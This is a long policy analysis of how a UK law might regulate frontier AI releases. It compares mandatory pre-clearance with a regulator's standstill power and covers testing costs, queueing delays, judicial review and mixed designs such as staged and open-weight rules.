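The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In May 2026, The Star put the institute's entire workforce at roughly 100, so fewer testers may be available.

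If a full review takes a team of eight testers 30 days, one team can do about 12 a year and three teams could barely complete 36. Five teams, or 40 testers, would leave some spare capacity. Dividing AISI's budget by 100 technical staff gives £660,000 each, which also covers support staff, grants and other overheads. At that rate, 40 testers would cost about £26 million a year, or £0.7 million for each of the 36 reviews.

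That estimate could be far too low. Dividing the same budget by 15 systems a year gives £4.4 million per system, and 36 reviews at that price would cost £158 million. This higher estimate is almost certainly too high, since AISI also does research unrelated to testing particular models. Neither estimate includes the lawyers and case officers a regulator would need to make and defend binding decisions.

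HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI in October. Over four years, that would add £30 million a year, enough to cover the lower estimate if AISI spent it all on reviews. But the money is for research and technical standards as well as testing. Forty testers would also be a large share of AISI's present staff, and hiring more is difficult because the same people can work for developers.

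Computing could become a bigger constraint than staff. AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, but it needs the developer's servers to test a closed model unless the developer hands over the weights. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A statute would have to determine whether the developer must provide its servers for free.

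### Why a 30-day review can take longer than 30 days

Models do not arrive at regular intervals, so some will queue even if the regulator has enough testers over the year. The Erlang C formula, a standard tool for staffing call centres, gives a rough estimate of the wait. The table below applies it to 36 reviews a year, assuming that cases arrive at random and that reviews average 30 days but vary widely.

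| Teams | Testers | Share of time busy | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 99% | About two years |
| 4 | 32 | 74% | 14 days |
| 5 | 40 | 59% | 3 days |

Developers would therefore face very long waits under a regulator that kept every tester busy, even though it would look efficient on paper. Real queues could be longer than those in the table, since rivals often launch within days of each other. If updates raised the caseload to 60 reviews, five teams would be busy 99% of the time, as three teams are with 36.

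If the regulator is overloaded, a pure pre-clearance rule makes developers wait longer to release their models. A fixed waiting period instead puts the public at risk, because some models launch without a proper review.

The review can also stop and restart. Suppose a developer waits 14 days for a testing team, and the 30-day review then pauses for 10 days while the developer supplies missing data. The testers find a weak safeguard, which takes the developer 20 days to fix, and a second test takes 15. The whole process takes 89 days. Some of that time is useful because it goes to fixing a real weakness. But when planning a launch, a developer has to allow for a delay this long even if its model turns out to need no changes.

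Reviews in different countries add to the wait if they happen one after another, as the White House wanted in September, according to Stan. A 30-day American review before the British one would extend the wait from 89 days to 119, unless the two governments shared results.

Users lose less than these figures suggest, because they can keep using the previous model while they wait and miss only the improvement. However, a frontier model may lead its rivals for only a few months, and a 30-day delay would take away about a quarter of a four-month lead.

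### Would developers launch late in the UK, or not at all?

The best evidence on this is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. It compares when the 375 releases reached the United States, the EU and the UK, and gives the most likely reason for each gap, judged from public sources. A release counted as affected if it came to Europe later than to the United States or not at all.

By that measure, developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK (about 26) and 11% in the EU (about 41). The total roughly matches the 68 cases that GovAI reports. The percentages count delayed and withheld releases together, so they do not measure how long British users typically waited.

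GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law and its limits on training with personal data. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Models that handle images, audio or video faced more obstacles than text models. For instance, OpenAI's video generator Sora launched in late 2024 but was still unavailable in the UK the following January, according to Fortune (2025). Meta held back more than the other companies, delaying or withholding about 15% of its releases in the UK and 26% in the EU.

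The most capable models were delayed much less. British users never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. EU users waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it ranked first, although software developers there could use it through the API from the start.

Delays have also become rarer, and GovAI found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026. Smith's claim that regulation "is already delaying" British access, which relies on the 7% figure, therefore fits earlier years better than 2026. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be the greater barrier, since some models go only to selected organisations and export controls took Fable 5 offline.

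The study cannot show how much delay a British pre-clearance rule would cause, because the UK had no such rule during those eight years. Data protection law let a company launch if it accepted the legal risk, whereas a pre-clearance rule would make every covered model wait. The study covers only four large American companies, so it gives no evidence of how a Chinese laboratory or a start-up would respond. GovAI also had to rely partly on companies' own explanations, and a company may blame regulation for delaying a product that was not ready. The study period ended before enforcement of the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models began.

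GovAI's study shows that companies will sometimes keep a product out of Britain for legal reasons. Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws but different rates of delay. GovAI thinks the likely reasons are that EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and were slower to explain how it applied to language models. A standstill power could therefore delay launches even when the regulator imposes no hold, if developers could not predict how the regulator would use it. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, wants policymakers to treat delayed access as one factor when they design AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*), and the evidence supports this modest request.

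Suppose the UK provides 4% of a developer's sales and a clearance file costs £0.7 million, the same as the lower estimate for a review. A model would need worldwide sales of about £18 million for its UK sales to cover that cost. Flagship models earn far more than that, so their developers would probably file and launch in the UK a little late. Specialised models and those from small companies are more likely never to be released there.

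### Defenders need new models, but also time

A delay could leave British organisations exposed to attacks that a new model would help them prevent. In October 2026 researchers used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that Smith says runs an estimated 70% of websites. The government's own plans rely on such tools. HM Treasury has promised £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million for a National Cyber Shield built on AI agents. If a review kept the best models from these projects, part of that money would be wasted.

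Attackers would keep working during a British review, and older models are often good enough for them. Google warned in evidence published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that attackers using AI agents can exploit slow patching. It also reported that criminals had found vulnerabilities by connecting less sophisticated models to software built for the purpose.

The opposite argument is that a delay gives defenders time to repair software before everyone gets the model. This works only if defenders can use the model during the delay. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and engineers can fix 20 a day. If defenders alone have the model for 30 days, they can fix 600 before attackers get it. If nobody has it during those 30 days, all 1,000 flaws will remain when attackers get it.

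Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a group that included Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, and more recently to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS. Defenders outside the group did not get the model and had to rely on members to fix the software they shared. A British pre-clearance rule could allow similar early access by exempting supply to vetted defenders during the review. A ban on all supply before clearance would delay release and lose most of the benefit, because defenders could not use the model in the meantime.

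The head start lasts only until attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that DeepSeek's release of the open-weight model R1 in January 2025 shortened any advantage that an American laboratory could gain by withholding a similar model. A regulator may also have little time to act. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and offered it online on 16 July 2026, then published the weights 11 days later. A regulator that learned of the model from the announcement and took 30 days to review it would have finished 19 days after the weights were published.

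### What a standstill power costs

Under a standstill power, the regulator would have to pay for monitoring every day, even though it would impose few holds. Its staff must follow launches, read incident reports, investigate tip-offs and retest live models when developers add new tools. A pre-clearance regulator would also need some of this monitoring if it could withdraw approvals.

A discretionary standstill power needs staff who can act at short notice. In the Fable 5 case, less than a day passed between Amazon's warning and the order. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.5 people working 37 hours each, or about 5.5 after allowing for leave. A regulator would need about 11 staff to keep one technical specialist and one lawyer on duty at all times.

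If a regulator with a standstill power fully tested only a third of the models it heard about, or 12 a year, two teams could do the work with some slack. It would need 27 people, including duty staff, compared with 40 testers under pre-clearance. Staffing would fall by only about a third, even though the regulator would do two-thirds fewer reviews. It might have to test every model to catch as many dangers as pre-clearance would, and then it would save no staff.

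Customers bear the largest hidden cost. A business waiting for a new model keeps using its old one, but a business that has already built a service on a model has to replace it when a hold begins. It must choose another model, rewrite its instructions and check that the results are still reliable, then perhaps repeat this when the hold ends. If 5,000 British organisations each spent 10 staff-days on this at £400 a day, one hold would cost them £20 million. The figure is invented, but it is not far below the lower estimate for a year of pre-clearance testing.

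Companies can protect themselves against a hold by keeping a second model ready. This costs money every year, even if the regulator never issues a hold, and a hospital would need to test the backup as carefully as the original. The regulator can reduce the damage from a hold by giving notice or suspending only the dangerous function, if it can do so safely.

### Do fixed costs favour large developers?

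A clearance file costs roughly the same to prepare whatever the developer's size. At £0.7 million, it would equal 0.07% of annual spending for a developer that spends £1 billion a year, but 3.5% for one that spends £20 million.

The delay would probably hurt a small developer more than the paperwork would. A large company can sell its existing models during a review, but a start-up with one product has salaries to pay and nothing to sell. If it spends £20 million a year, a 60-day wait would cost it about £3.3 million, nearly five times as much as the paperwork. Investors would take that into account, and some start-ups might launch abroad first or build on another company's model instead of training their own.

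Few small companies train models large enough for a frontier law to cover, so a sensible threshold would exempt most of them. The exceptions are companies with unusually efficient methods, which are also the most likely to challenge the leaders. A regulator could help them by charging fees in proportion to revenue and doing more of the testing itself. Waiving the review would be harder to justify, since a developer's small size doesn't make its model less dangerous.

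A standstill power would cost most small developers much less than mandatory pre-clearance, because the regulator would never issue a hold against them. But if the regulator did hold a small company's only product, the company might run out of money before it could respond to the evidence, whereas Google could carry on without one of its models for 45 days.

Many more small British companies use frontier models than train them. Pre-clearance would harm these users mainly by delaying their access to new models, which would put a company at a disadvantage if its American rivals got each one a month or two earlier. A standstill power would harm them mainly through sudden suspensions, which are a bigger risk than late access for a company that runs its whole service on a single model.

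## How predictable is each design, and what limits the regulator?

A developer planning a UK launch would want to know whether the law covers its model, what it must show the regulator and when it will get a final answer. A pre-clearance rule is usually clearer than a standstill power about coverage and timing, but it can be just as vague about what counts as safe enough.

### What a developer can know in advance

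Under a pre-clearance rule with a numerical threshold, a developer can normally work out whether the rule covers a new model, although modified versions are harder to judge. If the developer wrongly decides that a model isn't covered, the launch is illegal, so it needs a way to get a binding answer early, such as a written ruling within ten working days. Under a standstill power, the developer can launch lawfully without knowing whether its model is covered, but it can't predict from a definition whether officials will use the power on that model.

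A pre-clearance regime can have clear rules about waiting but a vague test for approval. Suppose Parliament bans each covered release until the regulator is "satisfied that the model is acceptably safe". Every developer would know that it had to wait, but two officials could read the same file and reach opposite decisions. They would have as much discretion as officials with a standstill power. They could also delay a release by asking for another test, without issuing an order that a court could examine.

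A numerical test reduces the regulator's discretion, but by less than it seems to. Suppose the law requires refusal if a model raises novices' success rate at a laboratory task linked to biological weapons by more than 10 percentage points. In an invented trial, six of 50 novices succeed without the model and ten of 50 succeed with it, a rise of 8 points. The model appears to pass, but the margin of error with such small groups is about 14 points either way, so the true rise could be well above 10. Cutting the margin to 2 points would take about 2,550 people in each group. Unless the statute also says whether to refuse a model when the result is uncertain, the regulator will decide case by case.

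Under a standstill power, the developer has nothing to prove until the regulator asks, but may not know what evidence would prevent a hold. The regulator could publish guidance on the dangers it looks for and the safeguards it expects. With good guidance, a standstill power could be more predictable on this point than a pre-clearance rule with a vague test.

A waiting period gives the developer a date, provided the regulator cannot keep stopping the clock, while pre-clearance without a deadline gives it none. Under a standstill power, the developer chooses its launch date but never gets a final answer, because a hold could arrive at any time. Pre-clearance therefore concentrates the uncertainty before launch, when no customers depend on the model. This advantage is smaller if the regulator can later withdraw its approval.

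### How companies reacted to American practice in 2026

In the summer of 2026, American developers had no clear answer to any of these questions. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported in late July that the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary all remained uncertain. OpenAI had spent a month showing GPT-5.6 to officials and knew it might have to stagger the launch. But according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI launched the model broadly 13 days after the limited release.

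Accounts differed on whether OpenAI needed permission. Sources told Tom's Hardware that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had called Sam Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its limited launch as voluntary. When the wider launch went ahead, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

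In May, David Sacks told President Trump that voluntary vetting could act as a de facto licensing regime and that a future administration might easily make it mandatory, according to a Politico story relayed by Fortune (2026). Five weeks later, the Trump administration was approving OpenAI's customers.

Executives at frontier companies told Politico that this case-by-case approach was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). One called it "a de facto European-style licensing regime", but the comparison is inaccurate because the EU's AI Act lets developers launch without clearance. Paul Lekas, of a trade association that represents leading AI companies, wanted a formal process set out in an executive order or a statute. NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release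 of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) reported complaints about conflicting directives from the White House and the Commerce Department. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its "unpredictable approach", according to Fortune (2026).

Companies were also afraid to ask for clarity. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) quotes an adviser to several laboratories as saying they seemed to be "walking on eggshells", because pressing the White House might bring export controls on them. This is a serious drawback of undefined power, since a developer that fears retaliation is unlikely to challenge even a weak case against its model.

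Some of the criticism was exaggerated. Saif Khan, a Biden-era official, described an "almost complete moratorium" on new releases, but Fable 5 returned on 1 July and GPT-5.6 launched widely on 9 July. More usefully, he attributed the confusion to officials who had dismissed the risks earlier and so had done no preparatory work and hired no experts. A British regulator that opened without enough testers would have the same problem, even under a well-drafted statute.

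The companies wanted a known procedure and their products back on sale, so these complaints do not amount to support for pre-clearance. A standstill power with a published test and firm deadlines would have provided much of what Lekas asked for.

### When does it pay to settle the law in advance?

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses the economics of how much of a law's detail to settle before people act. Kaplow calls a law a rule if its content is settled beforehand and a standard if it is settled afterwards. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides later what was reasonable.

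Rules usually take more work to write than standards, because someone has to determine the right answer in advance, but less work to use. Under a standard, each person has to predict how an official will apply it, and the official has to determine the answer in each case. Writing a rule is therefore worthwhile when many similar cases will arise, because the initial work applies to all of them.

Suppose researching a detailed safety test costs £10 million and saves the regulator and developer a combined £200,000 per review. The test would pay for itself after 50 reviews, which would take about 17 months at 36 reviews a year, the middle estimate for a British regulator's caseload. If models changed so fast that the test had to be completely replaced every year, it would lose money, because it would save only £7.2 million in that time.

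Frontier releases are few and varied. One model may be dangerous because it can hack networks, and the next because it runs for days without supervision. On Kaplow's reasoning, that favours a fairly open risk test under either design. But the number of cases includes everyone who has to consult the law, not just the developers whose releases are held. Even if a regulator issued only three holds a year, every other developer would still have to guess whether it might be next. People are also more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it requires, so a developer that knew the test early could build in safeguards during training.

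Fixed rules are better suited to procedure than to risk. Every case needs a notification form, a deadline, a decision-maker and a route of appeal, however much the models differ. Parliament could settle all of these once and leave the regulator to update the technical tests.

Both pre-clearance and standstill powers can rest on either precise rules or broad standards. If an approval test is vague, the developer learns what it requires before release but after paying to train the model, when much of the damage from guessing wrong has already happened. A standstill power tied to a precise list of dangerous abilities would give the developer more guidance when it makes its most expensive decisions.

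*Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) gives another reason to be wary of open tests in an industry with few companies. In the paper's model, a regulator that waits before setting a requirement can learn about companies' costs from how they behave in the meantime, but companies that guess the requirement wrong then have to pay to adjust. Large companies also behave strategically to influence the final requirement, which they cannot do with a rule fixed in advance. The leading AI developers could, for instance, all launch with the same weak safeguard and then argue that a stricter one was impractical.

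### What would UK courts require?

Even a broadly worded power has legal limits. A developer could ask the High Court for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether the regulator acted lawfully. The judge would not normally decide whether the model was dangerous.

A public body must use a power for the purpose for which Parliament granted it. The leading case is *R v Minister of Agriculture and Fisheries ex p. Padfield* (1968), decided by the House of Lords. Dairy farmers in south-east England complained about the price they received under a national milk scheme, and the minister refused to refer their complaint to a committee of investigation. Although the statute seemed to leave the choice to him, Lord Reid held that Parliament must have intended him to use his discretion "to promote the policy and objects of the Act", as Dobson quotes him, and that the courts decide what that policy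 and those objects are.

A minister with a power to prevent serious harm from AI could not lawfully use it to punish a developer for refusing a defence contract, but the motive would be hard to prove. *Padfield* also left ministers considerable discretion. Lord Upjohn accepted that a minister may have good policy reasons for refusing to refer a complaint, and said that a court can interfere only if those reasons show that the minister acted unlawfully (quoted in *Exercise of Ministerial Discretion*). After losing the case, the minister referred the complaint and the committee upheld it, but he still declined to change the scheme.

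Decisions must also be rational and procedurally fair. The usual test of rationality, from the *Wednesbury* case of 1948, is easy to meet because a decision fails only if no reasonable authority could have made it. *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013) shows that an order against a single company can still fail. In October 2009 the Treasury ordered British financial firms to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, citing Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court quashed the order in June 2013. A majority found it irrational and disproportionate to single out one bank for a risk that other Iranian banks also posed. A majority also held that the Treasury should have given the bank a chance to respond before making the order.

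A developer could make the same argument about a hold if rival models had the same dangerous ability and stayed on sale, as happened with Fable 5. But Bank Mellat waited more than three and a half years to win, and a frontier model would be obsolete by then. Courts also give ministers wide latitude on national security. In 2024 the High Court upheld an order that forced the investment group LetterOne to sell a small British broadband company.

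Published policy can narrow discretion further. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the Supreme Court approved two principles in *Lumba* (2011). A public body must follow its published policy unless it has good reason not to, and the policy must not be so rigid that officials stop considering individual cases. Luo (2025), in *Security, the Sussexes and Sir Geoffrey's Judgments*, describes the duty to follow policy as a free-standing principle. An AI regulator could therefore publish a numerical test for holds, and a developer could rely on it, but the regulator would have to listen to anyone with a serious argument for an exception.

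A regulator could not lawfully publish one test and secretly apply another. The High Court found that the Home Office had done this with applications for permission to stay in the UK and ruled the secret policy unlawful, according to Mondaq. Under a 2021 Supreme Court judgment published by The National Archives, a body with a discretionary power must sometimes formulate and publish a policy. A British regulator would therefore find it harder than the White House to run a review scheme on an undisclosed framework, though Parliament could allow it to keep secret the parts of a test that would help attackers.

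These principles apply to both designs, but a delay is harder to challenge than a decision. A hold is a dated document with an author, so the developer has a decision to challenge. If a pre-clearance regulator keeps asking for more evidence, the developer may have no refusal to contest and would have to persuade a court that the delay itself was unlawful.

### What can drafting add?

Ordinary public law is too slow and too general to make either design predictable. For instance, a regulator has no general common law duty to give reasons for its decisions, and a company that loses sales because of an unlawful order usually has no right to compensation. Parliament can write stronger protections into the statute.

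| Safeguard | Under a standstill power | Under a pre-clearance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stated risk test | Defines the harm and evidence that justify a hold | Defines the harm and evidence that justify refusal |
| Written reasons | Required for every hold and renewal | Required for refusals, conditions and pauses in the review |
| Notice | The developer can respond or fix the fault before a hold | The developer learns of likely objections before the deadline |
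| Expiry date | The hold lapses unless the regulator renews it on current evidence | The model counts as cleared if the regulator misses its deadline |
| Independent decision-maker | A regulator outside ministers' control issues holds | The same body decides applications |
| Fast appeal | A tribunal can lift the hold within days or weeks | A tribunal can overturn a refusal or order a decision |

The risk test should specify both a kind of harm and a level of proof. "Reasonable grounds to suspect" a serious danger would let a regulator act on early test results. "Imminent catastrophe", the phrase behind several American and British proposals, would give developers more protection but rule out most early holds. Parliament could use the lower standard for a short first hold and a higher one for any renewal.

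Warning a developer before imposing a hold on an open-weight model can defeat the hold's purpose, because the developer could publish the weights before the order arrives. The regulator needs to be able to impose the hold first and hear the developer within a day or two. Hosted models rarely justify acting without notice. Publishing the full reasons for a hold could teach others to use a jailbreak, so the regulator could give those reasons to the developer and publish a summary.

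Automatic clearance when a review misses its deadline is a tolerable risk for a hosted model if the regulator can suspend the model afterwards, but for open weights it could cause permanent harm. Parliament might instead require the regulator to apply to a tribunal for more time, so that a judge reviews any delay.

An appeal needs to be decided before the restraint ends. Fable 5 came back after 19 days, before any court had ruled. A tribunal that heard urgent cases within three working days and decided them within ten would have ruled in time. Its judges would need access to technical experts and secret evidence. They would also need to know whether to reassess the danger themselves or only check the regulator's reasoning. Reassessing the danger protects developers better but takes longer, and a tribunal is unlikely to understand a frontier model better than the regulator's testers do.

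A regulator's independence is harder to protect in law than a deadline is to set. Ministers can appoint the regulator's leaders, set its budget and give it a strategic direction, as the CMA's experience in 2025 showed. Merger law partly addresses this problem. Ministers can intervene in a merger on public interest grounds, such as the stability of the financial system, but they must issue a notice naming the ground and need Parliament's approval to add a new one. A similar rule for AI would let ministers overrule the regulator openly and make quiet pressure harder to justify.

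### Political holds or a captured regulator?

A standstill power looks easier to misuse because an official can aim it at one company. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon made that fear plausible in June, although nobody proved that the export order was retaliation. But a formal hold also opens the official to scrutiny, because they have to sign it, give reasons and explain why rival models remain on sale. Under a pre-clearance rule, an official could punish a company by reviewing its models slowly, and outsiders might mistake this for caution. Such treatment would be easier to detect if the regulator published how long each review took and who caused each pause.

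The threat of a hold is harder to control than a formal hold, because an informal request like the one OpenAI received leaves no order for a court to review. Parliament could require the regulator to record any request to delay a launch and publish it after a set period. It could also make requests lapse after a few days unless the regulator issued a formal hold. Officials could still make requests by phone, but developers would have a legal reason to ask for them in writing.

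The opposite danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. In December 2026 Sacks described Dario Amodei's proposals for mandatory risk assessments and audits as capture, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). Amodei had also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative National Review, objects that Amodei keeps asking the government to impose his own rules on all frontier companies. From the left, *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) supports regulation but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

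A company's support for a rule does not show that the rule is bad. Anthropic could sincerely fear its competitors' models and also benefit from a review that smaller companies could not afford. The companies also disagree with each other. In May, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks reportedly opposed the planned American executive order while OpenAI supported it, and Trump postponed signing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026). Two months later, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed and edited a draft of the framework for testing their own models. Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, but here the public could not see the draft or the final text, and so could not tell what the companies had changed.

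Pre-clearance gives companies more opportunities to capture the regulator, because the same few developers would negotiate with the same reviewers several times a year. Staff may also move between the regulator and the developers. Dean Ball, who wrote the White House's AI Action Plan, joined OpenAI in July, The Next Web reported. Capture would be harder to see under a standstill power, since it would consist mostly of holds that the regulator never issued. Pre-clearance leaves a signed approval for each model, which a parliamentary committee can examine after something goes wrong.

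A UK regulator seems more likely to be too lenient than too strict. Most of the leading developers are American, and ministers want their investment and early access to their models. Holding back one of their products could also lead the US government to complain. The CMA's recent record also suggests leniency is the greater risk, though one competition authority is limited evidence of how an AI regulator would behave.

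Appeal rights can make that leniency worse. If only developers can appeal, the regulator risks a lawsuit whenever it blocks a release but almost never when it allows one. Parliament could let affected groups, such as hospitals or consumer bodies, challenge a clearance or a refusal to issue a hold. Rivals might abuse that right to delay a competitor, so a challenge should not suspend a hosted model's release unless the tribunal orders it. For open-weight models, the tribunal would have to hear the case before the weights are published.

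## Can the two designs be combined?

Parliament could require approval for some launches and allow the rest without it, or forbid every covered launch for a few weeks and then allow it. Mixed designs are meant to fix a particular failure of the pure ones without taking on all their drawbacks. Four are realistic for frontier AI.

| Mixed design | Failure it addresses | What the regulator's silence means |
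|---|---|---|
| Extendable wait: compulsory notification, then a short waiting period that the regulator can extend | The regulator learns of a model too late, or takes too long to decide | Launch becomes lawful when the period ends |
| Narrow class: pre-clearance for a few kinds of model, call-in for the rest | Reviews of many harmless models, and dangerous models outside the threshold | No launch inside the class, free launch outside it |
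| Open-weight rule: pre-clearance for open weights, a standstill power for hosted models | Holds that arrive after the weights are public | No publication of weights, free launch for hosted models |
| Staged release: clearance needed to move from trusted users to the public | Decisions made without evidence from real use | Trusted users keep the model and the public waits |

### The extendable wait

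Under this design, a developer might have to notify the regulator 30 days before launch. If early tests look worrying, the regulator can extend the wait once, by another 30 days, and before the wait ends it can refuse the launch. The regulator is guaranteed some time with the model, and the developer knows the latest date it will get an answer.

The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, contains half of this design. The bill would make developers give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The agency could then offer only guidance, and the developer could legally ignore even a warning. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that release would not depend on the tests being complete, and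 that the bill has no rule for tests still unfinished after 21 days. If the agency could also extend the wait, testers who found a possible problem on day 20 could delay the launch while they checked it.

The bill's penalties also work better for hosted models than for open weights. A developer that fails to give access faces a fine of at least $100,000 a day, but first gets seven days to correct the failure by withdrawing the model and handing it to the agency. A developer that has already published the weights cannot fully withdraw them.

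### The narrow class

The UK already combines the two designs in its rules on company acquisitions. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must notify the government and wait for approval before acquiring certain companies in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. In the rest of the economy notification is voluntary, but White & Case's *UK FDI* explains that ministers can call in an acquisition up to five years after it closes. Ministers can use the Act to block the purchase of an AI company, but not to control the models it releases.

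According to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), the government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, of which 1,135 were compulsory. It called in 60 acquisitions for closer review, including six that nobody had notified (White & Case counts four). Ministers issued nine final orders, eight allowing the acquisition with conditions and one blocking it.

Only five of those nine orders came from notified acquisitions, so ministers would have missed at least four of the cases if they had been able to act only on advance notifications. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the call-in power matters.

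An AI law could limit mandatory approval to models with certain abilities, shown, for example, by a high score on tests related to biological weapons, or to flagship models from named developers. However, one of the main sanctions in the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* would not work for AI. Under section 13, an acquisition that needed approval and closed without it "is void", so the buyer does not legally own what it paid for. Parliament could also declare a model's release void, but that would not stop any copy of the model from working.

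That leaves fines, which the government has been reluctant to use. The Act allows penalties of up to £10 million or 5% of turnover, whichever is higher. The government identified 42 possible breaches in the latest year and accepted assurances about future conduct instead of fining anyone. White & Case reports that the government has never fined a company for failing to notify since the regime began in January 2022. Leniency is tolerable when ministers can still unwind the deal, but it would be much riskier for open weights, which can't be recalled after release.

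The Act also requires fairly little public disclosure. According to the UK Government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022), ministers must publish notice of each final order but need not publish anything about a case before that. If an AI law copied this rule, the regulator could hold up a model for months and then clear it without the public learning of the delay.

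### The open-weight rule

One way to combine the designs is to require approval only for releases that cannot be reversed. A developer would need approval to publish a model's weights, but could launch a hosted model after giving notice, because the regulator could still suspend it. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a more graduated version, in which a risk assessment determines how openly a developer may release each model.

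The American review scheme reportedly does the reverse and exempts open-weight models made by US companies (Hess, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, August 2026).

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes a common argument for exempting open-weight models from review. Users can remove these models' safeguards, sometimes within minutes, so the model that officials test is not the one that criminals will use. In the article's example, Andrew Yoon, research director of the non-profit CivAI, asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and got an answer. The argument supports testing open models without their safeguards, but it doesn't justify exempting them from review.

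Jurisdiction is a more serious problem, because the strictest rule would apply mainly to Chinese developers, over whom Britain has little power. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites AISI's July estimate that the leading open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability. A regulator that finds a dangerous ability in a hosted model would therefore have a few months to warn hospitals and power companies before open models that it can't stop have the same ability.

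The rule could also discourage open-weight releases, because a developer could avoid the review by keeping its model on its own servers. Universities and small companies might lack the money to prepare a file. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, recommends offering open-weight developers free evaluations and safety certification. It proposes this as an incentive to take part, but the same support would also reduce developers' costs under a compulsory review.

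### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer first supplies the model to a limited group, such as banks, hospitals and security companies, and needs clearance to release it more widely. Defenders can start repairing their systems, and the regulator can see how the model behaves in real work before deciding whether to clear the wider release. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through an informal version of this process in June and July 2026.

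*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo from the American think tank Third Way, proposes a statutory version. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get each model first, and any decision to block or release it would be time-limited and as reversible as possible. Warner's bill contains a related idea, a secure test facility where infrastructure operators could see how an unreleased model affects their own systems.

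At the second stage, the regulator also needs options other than approving or refusing the release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a "release gate" where a regulator that is not satisfied can ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Under staged release, trusted users could keep working with the model while the developer made those changes, so the delay would be less disruptive than under ordinary pre-clearance.

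Trusted users provide useful evidence about faults but little about misuse, because the regulator chose them for being unlikely to misuse the model. They can still look for weaknesses. Amazon found its jailbreak two days after Fable 5's public launch. A company with similar skills might have found it during a restricted first stage, when fixing it would have disrupted far fewer customers.

Choosing who gets early access gives officials considerable power. The Center for American Progress imagines a government that secretly treats the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. Commercial favouritism is a more likely problem, because early access to a model gives a bank or a software company an advantage over its rivals. The statute could reduce that risk by setting public entry criteria and letting any organisation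 that meets them apply.

The first stage could also last indefinitely. A developer that earns most of its money from large customers may be content to serve only them, and a nervous regulator will not rush to approve public release. A deadline for that decision would help. An open-weight model would have to stay on the developer's servers during the first stage, because a single leak by a trusted user would make the weights public.

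### Two models, day by day

Suppose two developers have each unknowingly built a model that can break into power station control systems. One plans to host its model and the other plans to publish the weights. Both notify the regulator on day 0 and hope to launch on day 14.

The extendable wait bars both launches for 30 days, and the regulator can add another 30. Under the open-weight rule, the developer needs to give only two weeks' notice before launching the hosted model, but needs approval to release the weights. Under either design, the regulator can suspend a hosted model after launch. All the dates are invented.

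| Day | What the regulator knows | Extendable wait, both models | Open-weight rule, hosted model | Open-weight rule, open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer's own test results | The 30-day wait starts | The two-week notice starts | The review starts |
| 14 | A week of its own tests has found nothing | Launch is still unlawful | The developer launches on schedule | Publication is still unlawful |
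| 25 | One test suggests a danger | The regulator extends the wait to day 60 | The model has been on sale for 11 days | The regulator keeps testing |
| 45 | Further tests confirm the danger | The regulator refuses both launches | The regulator issues a hold after 31 days on sale | The regulator refuses approval |

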